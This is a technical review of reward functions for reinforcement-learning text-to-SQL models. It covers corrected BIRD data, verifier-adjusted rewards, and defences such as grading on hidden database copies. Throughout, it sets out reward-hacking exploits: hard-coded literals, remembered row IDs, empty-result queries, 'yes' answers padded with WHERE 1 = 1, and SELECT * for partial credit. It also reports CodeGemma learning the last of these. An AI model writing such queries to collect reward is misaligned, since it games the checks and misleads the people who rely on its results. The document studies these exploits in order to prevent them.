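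*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) has the cleanest test of how wrong gold queries affect training. Zhu and Kang took 600 BIRD training items, corrected the 372 that had errors, and trained five models on each version. On test questions that another team had corrected, every model did 5.7% to 12.1% worse when trained on the original items. Both versions had the same number of items and covered the same databases, so the corrections most likely caused the difference.

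Zhu and Kang also tried an algorithm for unreliable rewards, which adjusts each reward using an estimate of how often rewards are wrong. It didn't reliably help. It treats errors as random, but the mistakes annotators make depend on the kind of question.

These two studies and the ReViSQL work have overlapping authors at the University of Illinois, but they aren't the only evidence that BIRD has many wrong gold queries. Klopfenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method, and the company Arcwise had already corrected about a third of BIRD Mini-Dev.

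### ReViSQL's modified reward

ReViSQL first replaced the training data with a corrected set, BIRD-Platinum, which contains the 2,500 checked items minus the 1.5% that couldn't be answered from the databases. BIRD-Platinum also specifies how to grade each item. If a question asks for any two papers by an author, any two correct titles earn the reward, and if a question asks for a ranked list, the order counts.

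The team then changed the reward, starting with a smaller payment for matches that VeriEQL refutes:

$$\rho = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the results differ,} \\ 0.8 & \text{if they match but VeriEQL refutes equivalence,} \\ 1 & \text{if they match and VeriEQL confirms or cannot decide.} \end{cases}$$

The penalty is only 0.2 because the verifier makes mistakes, but its effect depends on the other rewards in the group. If the rewards are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0, the GRPO formula gives the refuted query (0.8) an advantage of +0.24 and the two fully rewarded queries +0.73 each, so the update still reinforces the refuted query slightly. If the rewards are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the update discourages the refuted queries as strongly as if their reward were 0. If the refuted query is the only match in a group of four, its advantage is +1.73, the same as without the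 penalty.

The small penalty therefore works best on questions that the policy mostly gets right. These are also the questions where a false refutation does the most damage, because division by the standard deviation magnifies the gap of 0.2. (ReViSQL used CISPO, a relative of GRPO that limits large updates differently, so the exact numbers in its training may differ.)

The other change concerns BIRD's evidence notes. One question is what percentage of certain recipes are sodium-free, and the note defines sodium-free as `sodium = 0`. The policy wrote `sodium < 5` instead, which is a sensible guess about food labels but contradicts the note. If no recipe in the database has a sodium value between 0 and 5, both conditions select the same recipes and execution match rewards both. The team judged that 8 of 33 failures of a model trained on results alone came from ignoring a note in this way.

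To discourage this, the team required the policy to write two blocks. The first, due by its second turn, states what each note implies for the query. The second, due before submission, checks the query against every note. Each missing block lowers the reward by 0.1, so the total penalty is at most 0.2. A refuted match with both blocks missing still receives 0.6, more than any query with the wrong result.

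After this change, 1 of 23 failures came from ignoring a note, down from 8 of 33. The drop is encouraging, but the numbers are small (a one-sided Fisher test gives p ≈ 0.05) and the researchers classified the failures themselves. The reward checks that the blocks are present but not that they are correct, so a policy could satisfy it by copying the note into the block and then ignoring it. The low number of such failures suggests that this was uncommon.

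### What the data and the reward each contributed

The team compared four versions of Kimi-K2.6 on two corrected forms of BIRD Mini-Dev, each with 498 questions. Arcwise-Plat-SQL corrects only the gold queries, leaving any mistakes in the questions and notes. Arcwise-Plat-Full corrects the gold queries, questions and notes. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the untrained model. The "notes prompt" asks for the two blocks.

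| Training data | Prompt | Reward | Plat-SQL | Plat-Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Notes prompt | None | 0 | 0 |
| BIRD-Platinum | Plain | Result only | +7.2 | +5.0 |
| Original BIRD | Notes prompt | Modified | −7.0 | −5.0 |
| BIRD-Platinum | Notes prompt | Modified | +10.0 | +8.8 |

All the trained versions used the same training settings and the same rule for choosing the final model. The two versions with the modified reward differ only in their training data. The one trained on BIRD-Platinum had about a quarter as many training items, but scored about 17 points higher on Plat-SQL and 14 points higher on Plat-Full. Training on the original data made the model worse, which is the strongest sign that it had learned the annotators' errors.

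The modified reward might have made the original data more harmful, because when a correct query happens to return the same result as a wrong gold query, VeriEQL refutes their equivalence and the policy loses 0.2. But this probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The team also trained another model, Qwen3-235B, on each dataset separately with the result-only reward, and training on BIRD-Platinum was still better by 16.1 points on Plat-SQL and 11.0 on Plat-Full. It was also better by 11.8 and 14.0 points on two versions of Spider 2.0, so the model wasn't just learning the style of the experts who corrected BIRD.

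The reward contributes less, and its effect is less certain. On clean data, the modified version added 2.8 points on Plat-SQL, from 88.55% to 91.37% according to Thinking Machines, and 3.8 points on Plat-Full. These gains amount to about 14 and 19 more correct answers out of 498. The comparison appears to use one training run per version, so part of the gain could be chance.

The team introduced the VeriEQL penalty, the penalties for missing blocks and the new prompt together, and didn't test the two kinds of penalty separately on these benchmarks. The pilot on evidence notes suggests that the prompt and the missing-block penalties helped, but there is no comparable result for the VeriEQL penalty. The study therefore shows that execution match often rewards queries that VeriEQL refutes, but not that lowering the reward for those queries produces a better model.

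The gains of 7.2 and 5.0 points from training on results alone also include the effect of a change of prompt, because the untrained model received the notes prompt and the trained model received the plain one.

Even with clean gold queries, the reward will sometimes reject a reasonable answer. The team examined 64 cases in which the final model's most common wrong query disagreed with the corrected gold query, and judged that 44 came from ambiguous questions. One question asks about "Fresno schools", but Fresno is both a city and a county in California. The gold query filters by county, so the model scored zero for filtering by city.

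## Do policies hard-code answers or profit from empty results?

The wrong queries that ReViSQL's pilot rewarded look like honest mistakes. But a query can also return the right result without doing the work the question asks for, and a policy trained on rewards might learn to write such queries. Rai and colleagues wrote queries of this kind to see whether they would receive a reward, and also trained policies that had the chance to discover them. Most of the queries they wrote were rewarded, but there is no sign that the policies learned to write them.

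### Three exploits and what each one needs

The simplest exploit is `SELECT 3`, the made-up hack from earlier for the question "How many customers placed an order in 2023?" It returns the answer as a literal, a value typed into the query, so the policy needs the result before it submits. Many training setups let the policy get the result by running queries on the same database that the grader uses. *BIRD-RL* (2026), for example, gives its model one tool for exploring the database and another for submitting the final query. Without such access, the policy has to guess, which works only when there are few plausible answers, as with yes-or-no questions.

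A policy that found the 3 by running a correct query gains nothing by submitting the number instead, since both earn a reward of 1. Submitting a literal helps when the policy can work out the answer in pieces but can't write one query that computes it. For example, it might print the four rows of Orders and count the customers itself. A rule against queries that read no table would be easy to get around, because `SELECT 3 FROM Orders LIMIT 1` reads a table and still returns 3.

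A second exploit filters on row IDs that the policy saw while exploring:

`SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM Orders WHERE order_id IN (2, 3, 4)`

This query counts customers, but it replaces the condition on the year with a list of the rows that satisfy it. A policy can write such a query only if it has access to the data and the list is short enough to write out.

The third exploit returns no rows. Suppose the question is "Which customers placed an order in 2024?" Orders has no rows for 2024, so the gold result is empty, and this query matches it:

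`SELECT customer_id FROM Orders WHERE 1 = 0`

A query whose condition is never true returns no rows. A policy can write one without seeing any data, but it earns a reward only when the gold result is also empty. Writing such queries regularly therefore helps only if empty gold results are common or if the policy can predict them from the wording of a question.

Empty gold results also lead to rewards for unintentional mistakes. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues give the example of a query that looks for 'Female' in a column that stores 'F'. The query returns no rows, so it normally earns zero, but it earns full reward if the gold result is also empty. In the four prompted systems they analysed, an automatic detector flagged conditions of this kind in 4.0% to 26.5% of queries. When the gold result is empty, a group of four rollouts might contain one correct query, one with a misspelled value,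 one with the condition `1 = 0` and one that returns some rows. The first three would get an advantage of +0.58 and the last would get −1.73.

### Most designers remove empty gold results

Datasets can contain many gold queries that return nothing. *LLMSQL* (2025), which presents a cleaned-up version of WikiSQL, reports that 49.25% of WikiSQL's queries had empty results, including sums and averages over no rows. About two-fifths of these were empty only because the query and the table capitalized text differently. The share depends on how the database software treats capitals, so Seq2SQL, which was trained on WikiSQL in 2017, may have encountered fewer empty results.

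Recent training sets usually leave out questions whose gold query returns an empty result. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) excluded them because they can produce "spurious or uninformative rewards". It also removed queries that ran for more than five seconds. Together, the two filters cut BIRD's training set from 9,428 questions to 8,017 and Spider's from 8,659 to 6,972. Some of the removed queries were only slow, so at most 15% of the BIRD questions and 19% of the Spider questions had empty gold results. For a synthetic dataset that came without any data, Yao and colleagues had a language model generate rows until the gold query returned something.

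*SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) applies the same filter, but to avoid questions on which every rollout earns zero, because they give GRPO nothing to learn from. This reason fits gold queries that crash. But a gold query that returns nothing is easy to match under the comparator the paper describes, so too many rollouts may earn the reward rather than too few. Zhu and Choi also had their experts check that each question in BIRD-Platinum has a non-empty answer. Rai and colleagues went a little further and dropped any question whose reference result was empty, consisted only of missing values, or was a single zero.

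The filter has a drawback, because an empty result is sometimes correct. *Memo-SQL* (2026) makes this point about an evaluation script that discarded every candidate query with an empty result. It gives the example of searching a newly launched service for customers who spent more than 1,000 on electronics in 2024. A policy trained without such cases might learn to loosen a query's conditions until it returns some rows. *SIRIUS-SQL* builds in a similar tendency at test time by treating an empty result as a fault and accepting a repair only if the new query returns rows.

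### Grading on databases the policy never sees

Removing questions with empty answers doesn't stop a policy from hard-coding literals and row IDs. These exploits work because the policy explores the same database that the grader uses. Rai and colleagues therefore also ran each final query on hidden copies of the database with some of the data changed.

Each copy of the database has one kind of change to the rows the question is about. Some changes alter the correct answer, for instance by adding new customers or deleting 30% of the existing ones, so a hard-coded answer should be wrong. Other changes keep the correct answer the same but add rows that expose a particular mistake. For example, an extra order for an existing customer exposes a missing DISTINCT, and a payment split into two instalments exposes a join that counts the same order twice.

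For the question about 2023, suppose that customer 17 places another order that year in one copy, and that a new customer places an order in the other:

| Query | Original | Copy with repeat order | Copy with new customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct query | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| `COUNT(*)` instead of distinct customers | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| `SELECT 3` | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `order_id IN (2, 3, 4)` | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All four queries earn full reward on the original database. The copy with the repeat order exposes only `COUNT(*)`, and the copy with the new customer exposes only the two exploits, so the grader needs both kinds of change.

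Rai and colleagues defined two ways to combine the results. Let $C_0$ be 1 if the query matches the reference on the original database and 0 otherwise, and let $C_1, \dots, C_K$ be the same for the K hidden copies. The strict reward requires a match everywhere, and the mean reward pays the share of copies matched:

$$R_{\text{strict}} = C_0 \, C_1 \cdots C_K, \qquad R_{\text{mean}} = C_0 \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k.$$

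In the example, each of the three wrong queries earns 0 under the strict reward and 0.5 under the mean reward.

The effect of the 0.5 depends on the rest of the group. If the other three rollouts are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the wrong query has an advantage of −1.73. Grading on the original database alone would have given all four the same reward and no update. If the other three rollouts get zero reward, the wrong query has an advantage of +1.73, the same as without the copies. The mean reward therefore doesn't discourage hard-coded literals on questions the policy can't solve, where a literal would be most useful. The strict reward gives every rollout in that group zero, so the group has no effect.

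Using the copies adds only about a millisecond of processor time per rollout. They are made before the query is generated, whereas VeriEQL takes the query and searches for a database that exposes a bug in it. A query with a bug that none of the copies exposes will therefore pass.

### The audit

Before training anything, Rai and colleagues measured which queries would receive a reward under each reward function. They generated small databases for an imaginary retailer, each with eight tables and about 50 customers, along with 1,302 questions about them. For these questions they assembled 2,847 correct queries, 1,814 with deliberate, realistic bugs, and 2,839 constructed to hack the reward.

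| How the grader checks a query | Broken queries paid in full (%) | Constructed hacks paid in full (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original database, set matching | 37.5 | 54.1 |
| Original database, strict matching | 29.5 | 54.1 |
| Plus hidden copies picked at random | 16.8 | 1.9 |
| Plus hidden copies from a generator not aimed at these bugs | 17.2 | 2.3 |
| Plus hidden copies picked to expose these bugs | 1.5 | 2.0 |

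All rows except the first use strict matching, and the rows with hidden copies use the strict reward. The 16.8% is the fairest estimate of what hidden copies can do, because it doesn't assume the designer knows the bugs in advance. It is a 43% relative reduction, which falls short of the researchers' preset target of 50%.

The 54.1% figure depends on how many hacks of each type the researchers wrote. They wrote 1,302 literals, 1,302 queries that return no rows and 235 queries with hard-coded row IDs. On the original database, every literal and every row-ID query was rewarded, and (1,302 + 235) / 2,839 = 54.1%. None of the empty queries were rewarded, because the researchers had excluded all questions with empty answers. Without the empty queries, the figure would have been 100%. Because the empty-result exploit had already failed on the original database, the audit also can't show how well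 the copies deal with it.

With the randomly picked copies, none of the 1,302 literals earned full reward, but 54 of the 235 row-ID queries (23%) still did. Those 54 make up the remaining 1.9% (54 / 2,839). They earned full reward because the copy that changed the answer kept the same row IDs. For example, if a copy changes how much each customer spent but not which customers qualify, a query that lists those customers by ID still returns the right totals. The overall figure is therefore low mostly because of the literals.

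No version of the reward rejected any of the 2,847 correct queries. This is partly because the researchers kept a question only if its reference query agreed with a separate program on every database and with every alternative wording of the query. Real benchmarks have ties and ambiguous questions, where testing on extra databases is more likely to reject an acceptable answer.

The copies also missed some bugs completely. One type of broken query counted all customers, including those who had never ordered, and 40.0% of these queries received the reward with or without the copies. For queries that ignored refunds, the share fell only from 54.5% to 37.7%. A copy exposes a bug only if someone has thought to change the relevant rows. For example, testing on a single database rewarded 92.1% of queries with mistakes at the edges of a date range, and adding an extra copy with orders moved to the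 first and last days of the year reduced that to 32.9%.

A simpler remedy would be to use a bigger database, where accidental matches are rarer. With 500 customers instead of 50, only 0.8% of broken queries passed. Rai and colleagues also tried one database of 150 customers, about as large as the original and two copies combined. Only 7.8% of the broken queries earned a reward on it, fewer than with the random copies, but every literal query and every row-ID query still did. A policy that can explore a large database can read the answer from it as easily as from a small one.

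### The Spider test suites

Evaluators tested queries on multiple databases well before anyone did so to compute a reward. In 2020, Ruiqi Zhong, Tao Yu and Dan Klein published test suites for Spider in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*. Test-suite accuracy counts a query as correct only if its result matches the gold result on every database in the suite, so it is stricter than execution accuracy, which uses only one database.

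Rai and colleagues used these suites to check the published predictions of eight systems on Spider. Between 8.1% and 14.9% of the queries that matched on the original database failed on another. One system based on Claude had 833 matches, of which 124 failed. These figures are upper limits, because some failures come from ties or ambiguous gold queries. They don't measure hacking, but they show that ordinary systems often write incorrect queries that pass when tested on a single database.

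### A reward that paid for "yes"

Some SQL rewards don't compare results. *AgentTune* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library for training agents that use tools. The library includes 26 ready-made reward functions, some of them for SQL. Rai and colleagues used the library for their own training and found an exploit in one of its SQL rewards.

The exploit applies to questions with a yes-or-no answer. It always answers "yes" and pads its query with

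`WHERE 1 = 1`

which is true of every row and so filters nothing. The reward apparently gave credit for having a condition without checking whether the condition did anything. Of the 360 test questions, 314 had "yes" as the right answer. On those the exploit scored 3.10, the same as an honest query. On the other 46 it scored −2.0, which gives an average of (314 × 3.10 − 46 × 2.0) / 360 = 2.45, against 3.10 for honest queries.

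The exploit works without access to the data if the test set has far more "yes" answers than "no". An execution-match reward would have a similar weakness on these questions if the expected result were the word itself, because `SELECT 'yes'` would match 87% of the time. Balancing the answers would make the exploit succeed less often under either reward.

Rai and colleagues reported the problem and supplied a fix, which the library's maintainers accepted. The fix also repaired a bug that made the reward treat every query as returning no rows. With the fix, the exploit scores 2.20. The gap between the exploit and a legitimate query becomes wide only when the user also turns on an optional term that compares the query's result with the correct result. The exploit then scores 1.20 and a legitimate query 5.10. This was a constructed exploit, and there is no report of a policy learning it.

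### Training with the harder reward

To test whether closing these holes produces a better model, Rai and colleagues trained two versions of their model from the same starting point. One received the ordinary reward from the original database, with strict matching, and the other received the mean reward from the hidden copies. Each run had 60 steps, with four questions per step and six rollouts per question. They repeated both versions with three random seeds, which changed the question order and other random choices in training.

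The test set had 331 questions of kinds that had not appeared in training. An answer counted as correct only if it matched on the original database and on four further copies, made by a different generator. The starting model scored 9.4%.

| Seed | Original database only (%) | Hidden copies (%) | Difference (points) | Difference on Spider (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 9.0 | −3.7 | +1.9 |
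| 1 | 7.6 | 8.8 | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 7.6 | −7.2 | +3.3 |
| All three | 11.7 | 8.4 | −3.2 | +1.6 |

The harder reward did not help on the retailer questions, where models trained with it did slightly worse on average than the starting model. On Spider, it gave slightly higher test-suite accuracy than the ordinary reward (29.3% against 27.8%). Part of that gap arose because training with the ordinary reward made some models worse than the starting model, which scored 29.1%.

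Seed 1 reverses the sign of both differences. With only seed 0, the researchers would have found a loss of 3.7 points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to −2.3. Such single-seed intervals account for the limited number of test questions but not for the randomness of training. When the researchers treated each seed as one observation, the interval ran from −13.7 to +7.3 for the retailer questions and from −3.2 to +6.4 for Spider, so neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The differences between seeds had a standard deviation of 4.2 points. At that level of variation, reliably detecting a true effect of 3 points would take about 17 seeds per reward, while most comparisons of text-to-SQL rewards appear to use one.

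### Why the harder reward made no clear difference

Rai and colleagues attribute the result to the two rewards rarely disagreeing. Most rollouts in training matched on the original database, and few of those matches failed on a hidden copy, so the rewards differed on only about 5–7% of rollouts. When the researchers recalculated the rewards for one run, the mean reward gave a learning signal in only 28 of the 240 groups, compared with 26 for the ordinary reward.

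This explanation fits the main experiment well but doesn't fully account for a second one, in which the researchers trained on 36 hard questions with the strict reward and one seed. They chose these questions because 89% of the starting model's matches on them were lucky. The rewards differed much more often than in the main experiment. In the run with the ordinary reward, 53 groups had a learning signal, and a recalculation showed that the mean reward would have given 105. Yet the model trained with hidden copies scored 6.3% on the retailer questions and the model trained without them scored 7.1%, both below the starting model's 9.4%. A different training method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, also showed no benefit from grading on the copies, scoring 8.1% with them and 9.7% without.

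The test questions may be part of the reason. Of the 331 questions, 214 involved out-of-date records, such as a customer's previous membership level, and no training question covered these. A reward that penalizes one kind of bug more reliably is unlikely to help much with a different kind. The model was also weak for the task. Cohere's Command A, a much larger model, answered 81.0% of the same questions correctly from a single prompt with no tools.

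Even so, the second experiment contains the clearest sign of harm from the ordinary reward. Under that reward, the share of rollouts that matched on the original database but failed on a copy rose from 58.8% to 72.9% during training. With hidden copies, it stayed at about 53%. In the main experiment, it fell under both rewards. This suggests that where most matches are lucky, training reinforces queries that match by luck. A learned hack could also produce a rising share, but the rise comes from one run on 36 questions, and the study doesn't report what the queries were. They could be ordinary mistakes that the policy repeated because they kept earning reward.

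### Has any policy learned these exploits?

To look for hacks directly, Rai and colleagues read 48 of their models' wrong answers on the retailer questions, along with the steps that led to them. They took 16 from each of three models: the starting model and the two versions in the main experiment. None was a hack. The most common error, with 11 cases, was using the order date when the question asked about the payment date. Eighteen of the 48 had matched on the original database, and these too were ordinary mistakes, such as counting rows instead of adding up quantities.

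This is reassuring but weak evidence. Only 16 of the answers came from a policy trained with the ordinary reward, which gives credit for literals. Finding none among those 16 is compatible with hard-coding in up to about 17% of wrong answers. The prompt also required the final query to compute the answer from the tables and prohibited hard-coded values. A policy without that instruction might behave differently.

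The researchers also tried to provoke a hack by adding a table called saved_reports to every database, with the correct answers to half of the questions. The hidden copies kept the same saved answers even where the correct answer had changed, so a query that read the table would earn the ordinary reward but fail on those copies. The model never read the table on its own in 360 attempts, so the researchers added the trick to 35 of the 353 examples used to prepare it. It then read the table in 16.9% of its test answers.

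Reinforcement learning then nearly eliminated the habit under both rewards, reducing it to 2.1% of test answers with the ordinary reward and 1.5% with the strict one. During training, the ordinary reward gave credit for reading the table in 39 of 60 cases (65%). But rollouts that read the table received an average reward of 0.65, against 0.88 for the others. Because reading the table was rewarded less on average than honest attempts, the pilot couldn't show whether hidden copies prevent a hack from spreading.

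No known report describes a text-to-SQL policy that learned in training to return literals, filter on remembered row IDs or match empty results. The documented hacks are different. Kulkarni and Srikumar trained a model that learned to return too much data in order to collect partial credit. *Teaching a Smol Model to Write SQL Queries*, by a hobbyist named diicell, describes a policy that stopped running its queries and was rewarded only for their form.

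The lack of reports may be partly because few people have looked. An execution-match reward counts a hard-coded correct answer as a success, so a training curve wouldn't reveal the problem. Someone would have to read the queries or run them on changed data. The choice of model may also matter, since many text-to-SQL policies, including those of Yao and colleagues, start from Qwen models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which studied programming tasks rather than SQL, found that a Qwen model learned to hack only slowly in reinforcement learning. When not asked to look for hacks, Qwen used them in under 5% of cases, compared with about 25% for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS.

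A policy would be more likely to hard-code literal values if it could explore the grading database, the questions were too hard for it to answer with one query, and nothing told it not to. Rai and colleagues likewise conclude that a test is informative only if a hack yields more reward than solving the task, for example on questions the policy can't solve.

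## What happens when a partly correct result earns partial credit?

The clearest hack of a partial-credit reward comes from CodeGemma, as observed by Kulkarni and Srikumar. The right answer was a single city, Kuala Lumpur, but the model used `SELECT *` over four joined tables and returned everything about an athlete's medals.

### Why returning everything paid

The query earned 101 points, the most an inexact answer could get, while an exact answer would have earned 1,101. It got one point for running without an error and the full 100 for what Kulkarni and Srikumar call the normalized overlap between the returned answer and the right one. The extra medals and tournaments evidently did not lower its overlap score.

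Training compared only two queries per question, so `SELECT *` wins against a wrong answer and loses to a right one, whatever the gap in points. `SELECT *` should therefore win more often than it loses on questions that the model gets right less than half the time. Before training, CodeGemma answered 71% of the easy test questions correctly, 63% of the medium ones and 32% of the hard ones, so `SELECT *` would have had an advantage mainly on hard questions.

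By the same reasoning, SQLCoder had even more to gain from writing `SELECT *` over joined tables, because it answered only 13% of the hard questions correctly. Yet it did not learn to do this. Reinforcement can only strengthen what a model already writes sometimes, and SQLCoder may rarely have written such queries. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

It is also unclear how often CodeGemma came to return everything. The paper gives one example and no count, but its test results suggest that the final model rarely did this. If CodeGemma had returned everything on one question in ten, its overlap score should have been about ten points higher than its exact-match score, but the gap was only 0.73 points, the same as before training. Kulkarni and Srikumar kept whichever version of the model did best on a development set, which may have excluded versions that did this more often. Still, the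 hack may partly explain why CodeGemma's accuracy hardly moved (49.48% before training, 49.65% after) while SQLCoder's rose 18 points.

### Penalizing surplus data

The obvious repair is to make surplus data costly. Let $V$ be the collection of cell values in a query's result and $V^*$ the collection in the gold result, with repeats counted. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|V \cap V^*|}{|V^*|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|V \cap V^*|}{|V|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

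Recall is the share of the right answer that the query returned. Precision is the share of the returned values that belong to the right answer. F1 is high only when both are high.

The Orders table can show what difference this makes. Its orders 1 to 4 were for 40, 25, 60 and 15, and customers 17, 17, 21 and 35 placed them. With the year column, the table has 16 cells. Take two questions, each with an honest mistake:

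- "Which orders were for at least 25?" The answer is 1, 2 and 3. The honest mistake is to write `amount > 25`, which loses order 2.
- "Which customer placed the largest order?" The answer is 21. The honest mistake is to sort the wrong way, which returns customer 35.

The alternative in both cases is `SELECT * FROM Orders`. The last column of the table below is the mean of precision, recall and a row-count term, which is the smaller number of rows divided by the larger.

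| Question and query | Recall | F1 | Average with row count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders of at least 25: `SELECT *` | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Orders of at least 25: honest mistake | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Largest order: `SELECT *` | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Largest order: honest mistake | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

On the first question, recall gives `SELECT *` a higher score than the honest mistake, while the other two formulas do the opposite. The row-count term doesn't correct recall's ranking, because it also scores `SELECT *` higher. `SELECT *` returns four rows instead of three and scores 0.75, while the honest mistake returns two and scores 0.67.

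On the second question, all three formulas favour `SELECT *`. A wrong single value has no overlap with the right one, so any query that returns the right value anywhere in its output scores higher. A longer table would shrink this lead but not reverse it. Even with a small lead, `SELECT *` gets a large advantage under GRPO. If three queries return the wrong customer and score 0, `SELECT *` at 0.12 gets the same advantage as a correct query would in its place. CodeGemma's question about Kuala Lumpur also had a single value as its answer, so a precision term alone might not have prevented the hack.

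Precision does reward narrower output. `SELECT customer_id FROM Orders` returns only the four customer entries, and its F1 on the second question is 0.40. When the two queries appear in the same group, the policy will learn to drop the useless columns and might then learn to pick the right row. Under recall, both queries score 1, so the update doesn't favor the narrower one.

Overlap can also be a coincidence. The answer to "How many customers placed an order in 2023?" is 3, and `SELECT *` gets a recall of 1 because there is an order number 3. Small counts are especially easy to match this way.

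If any rollout in the group is exactly right, `SELECT *` usually scores below the group average and the update discourages it. The risk of reinforcing it is greatest on questions where every rollout fails, which are the ones designers add partial credit for. These claims are calculated from the formulas, and no paper discussed here reports a policy that learned to return everything under a reward with a precision term.

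### Three rewards built on partial results

Papicchio and colleagues use all three ingredients in *Think2SQL*: cell precision, cell recall and a comparison of row counts that they call tuple cardinality. In their own example, a query returns the right rows with one column too many. An exact-match reward pays it nothing, but its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. They combine the three terms into a score, $R_{QA}$, that is 1 for every correct result. The simpler version of their reward is 0.95 times this score plus 0.05 for correct formatting. The other version, which they call gated, is

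$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the query does not run,} \\ 0.1 & \text{if it runs, } R_{QA} \le 0.1 \text{ and the format is right,} \\ R_{QA} & \text{if it runs and } R_{QA} > 0.1. \end{cases}$$

A query that runs but gets nothing right still earns the minimum reward of 0.1, which distinguishes it from a query that doesn't run. Papicchio and colleagues suspect that this minimum encouraged their largest model to take shortcuts, but they infer this from lower scores and don't describe any queries that show it.

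Another weakness is that neither version of the formula gives extra reward for an exact match, and the three terms, as the paper describes them, don't check which values belong in the same row. Suppose a question asks for each customer who ordered in 2023 and the amount of the order. The correct result pairs customer 17 with 25, customer 21 with 60, and customer 35 with 15. A faulty join might instead pair 17 with 60, 21 with 15, and 35 with 25. This result has all the right values, no extra ones and the right number of rows, so it would earn the same reward as the correct one.

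An exact-match bonus solves that problem. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SQLConductor*, start from F1 over cell values and add 1 if the result is correct. The full reward is

$$r = 0.8 \times (F_1 + \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]) + 0.2 \times \mathbf{1}[\text{runs}].$$

A correct query earns 1.8 and the mismatched pairs earn 1.0. On the question about the largest order, `SELECT *` earns 0.29 and a query that returns the wrong customer earns 0.20, so `SELECT *` still earns more.

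The policy in *SQLConductor* has less opportunity to exploit this than CodeGemma did, because it doesn't write SQL. It chooses the next step, such as looking up stored values, drafting a query or revising one, and larger models that receive no training carry it out. The policy could still learn to favour steps that tend to produce bulky results, though the paper doesn't report this.

The reinforcement learning stage also focuses on questions that an earlier search seldom solved, where a group of rollouts is most likely to contain no correct answer. This stage raised execution accuracy on BIRD's development set from 70.7% to 71.2%, a gain of about eight questions. Zhu and colleagues did not train a version without the F1 term, so the result doesn't show whether partial credit helped.

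Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SQL-ASTRA*, compare whole columns instead of cells. If the two results contain the same set of rows, the reward is 1. Otherwise, the program reduces each column to the set of distinct values in it and counts how many gold columns have an identical set somewhere in the query's result. With $M$ matches, $N_G$ gold columns and $N_P$ columns in the query's result, the reward is

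$$R = 0.8 \times \frac{M^2}{N_G \, N_P}.$$

By this measure, all four queries in the earlier table score zero. `SELECT *` returns orders 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 3, and customers 17, 21 and 35 instead of 21 alone. CodeGemma's query would also have scored zero, because it returned other cities besides Kuala Lumpur. A query with surplus columns gets credit only if at least one of its columns contains the right set of values. For example, `SELECT *` with the correct filter on the amount matches one column out of four and scores 0.2.

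The factor of 0.8 penalizes mismatched pairs. The faulty join above returns the right customers and the right amounts but pairs them wrongly, so it scores 0.8 rather than 1. Because the first test is ordinary set matching, a correct result with its columns swapped also scores 0.8, and a query that lacks a needed DISTINCT can still score 1.

Column-set matching is hard to exploit by returning everything, but it also gives most near misses no credit. The query that mistakenly left out order 2, for example, gets none. When Li and colleagues scored an untrained 7-billion-parameter model this way on BIRD's development set, 805 of its 1,534 queries were wrong. Only 110 of those received any credit, and the other 86% all got the same score.

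This may explain why the measured benefit is small. With one query per question, training with column-set matching instead of a right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy from 58.5% to 59.4% on BIRD and from 79.2% to 79.3% on Spider. An appendix to the preprint, *SQL-ASTRA* (2026), reports that the BIRD score was 60.1% when the factor of 0.8 was lowered to 0.7, and 59.2% when it was lowered to 0.6. A change that the researchers consider negligible moved the score by as much as 0.7 points, which is most of the 0.9-point gain.

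### Credit for improving across turns

Many policies write several queries per question, and a reward can also give credit for progress from one query to the next. Zhang and colleagues do this in *Progress-SQL*, which allows up to four attempts. After each wrong attempt in training, a program compares the query with the gold query and shows the policy which clauses differ, for example that a join is missing. The policy doesn't get these hints during testing.

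The program also scores how closely each query resembles the gold query, from 0 to 1. Half of this score comes from the structure of the query, where joins and filters count most, and half from its wording. The credit is therefore for the form of the query rather than for its result. If $\Delta$ is the score of the last query minus the score of the first, the improvement term is

$$R_{\text{improve}} = \begin{cases} \Delta & \text{if } \Delta > 0, \\ -0.25 & \text{if } \Delta \le 0. \end{cases}$$

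The rest of the reward gives a rollout 0.5 points for the right format, another 0.5 if its first and last queries both run, and 2 points for a correct result on the first attempt. The points for a correct result halve with each further attempt.

Measuring progress from the policy's own first query creates an odd incentive, since a worse first query leaves more room to improve. The formulas make it possible to check when a weak start would pay. Suppose that a weak query resembles the gold query with a score of 0.3 and a good one with a score of 0.9, and that all the queries run. The last column shows what happens if the payment for a correct result no longer halves:

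| Rollout | Full reward | Without halving |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the first attempt | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Weak first query, correct on the second attempt | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Good but wrong first query, never improves | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Weak first query, ends good but wrong | 1.60 | 1.60 |

A rollout ends as soon as the result is correct. If that happens on the first attempt, the first query is also the last, so $\Delta$ is zero and the formula, as the paper prints it, subtracts 0.25. Even so, on questions that the policy can answer straight away, starting with a weak query earns no more under the full reward than answering correctly at once, unless $\Delta$ is more than 0.75. Such a large improvement is hard to arrange on simple questions, where even an unrelated query resembles the gold query to some extent because two queries without joins count as agreeing about joins.

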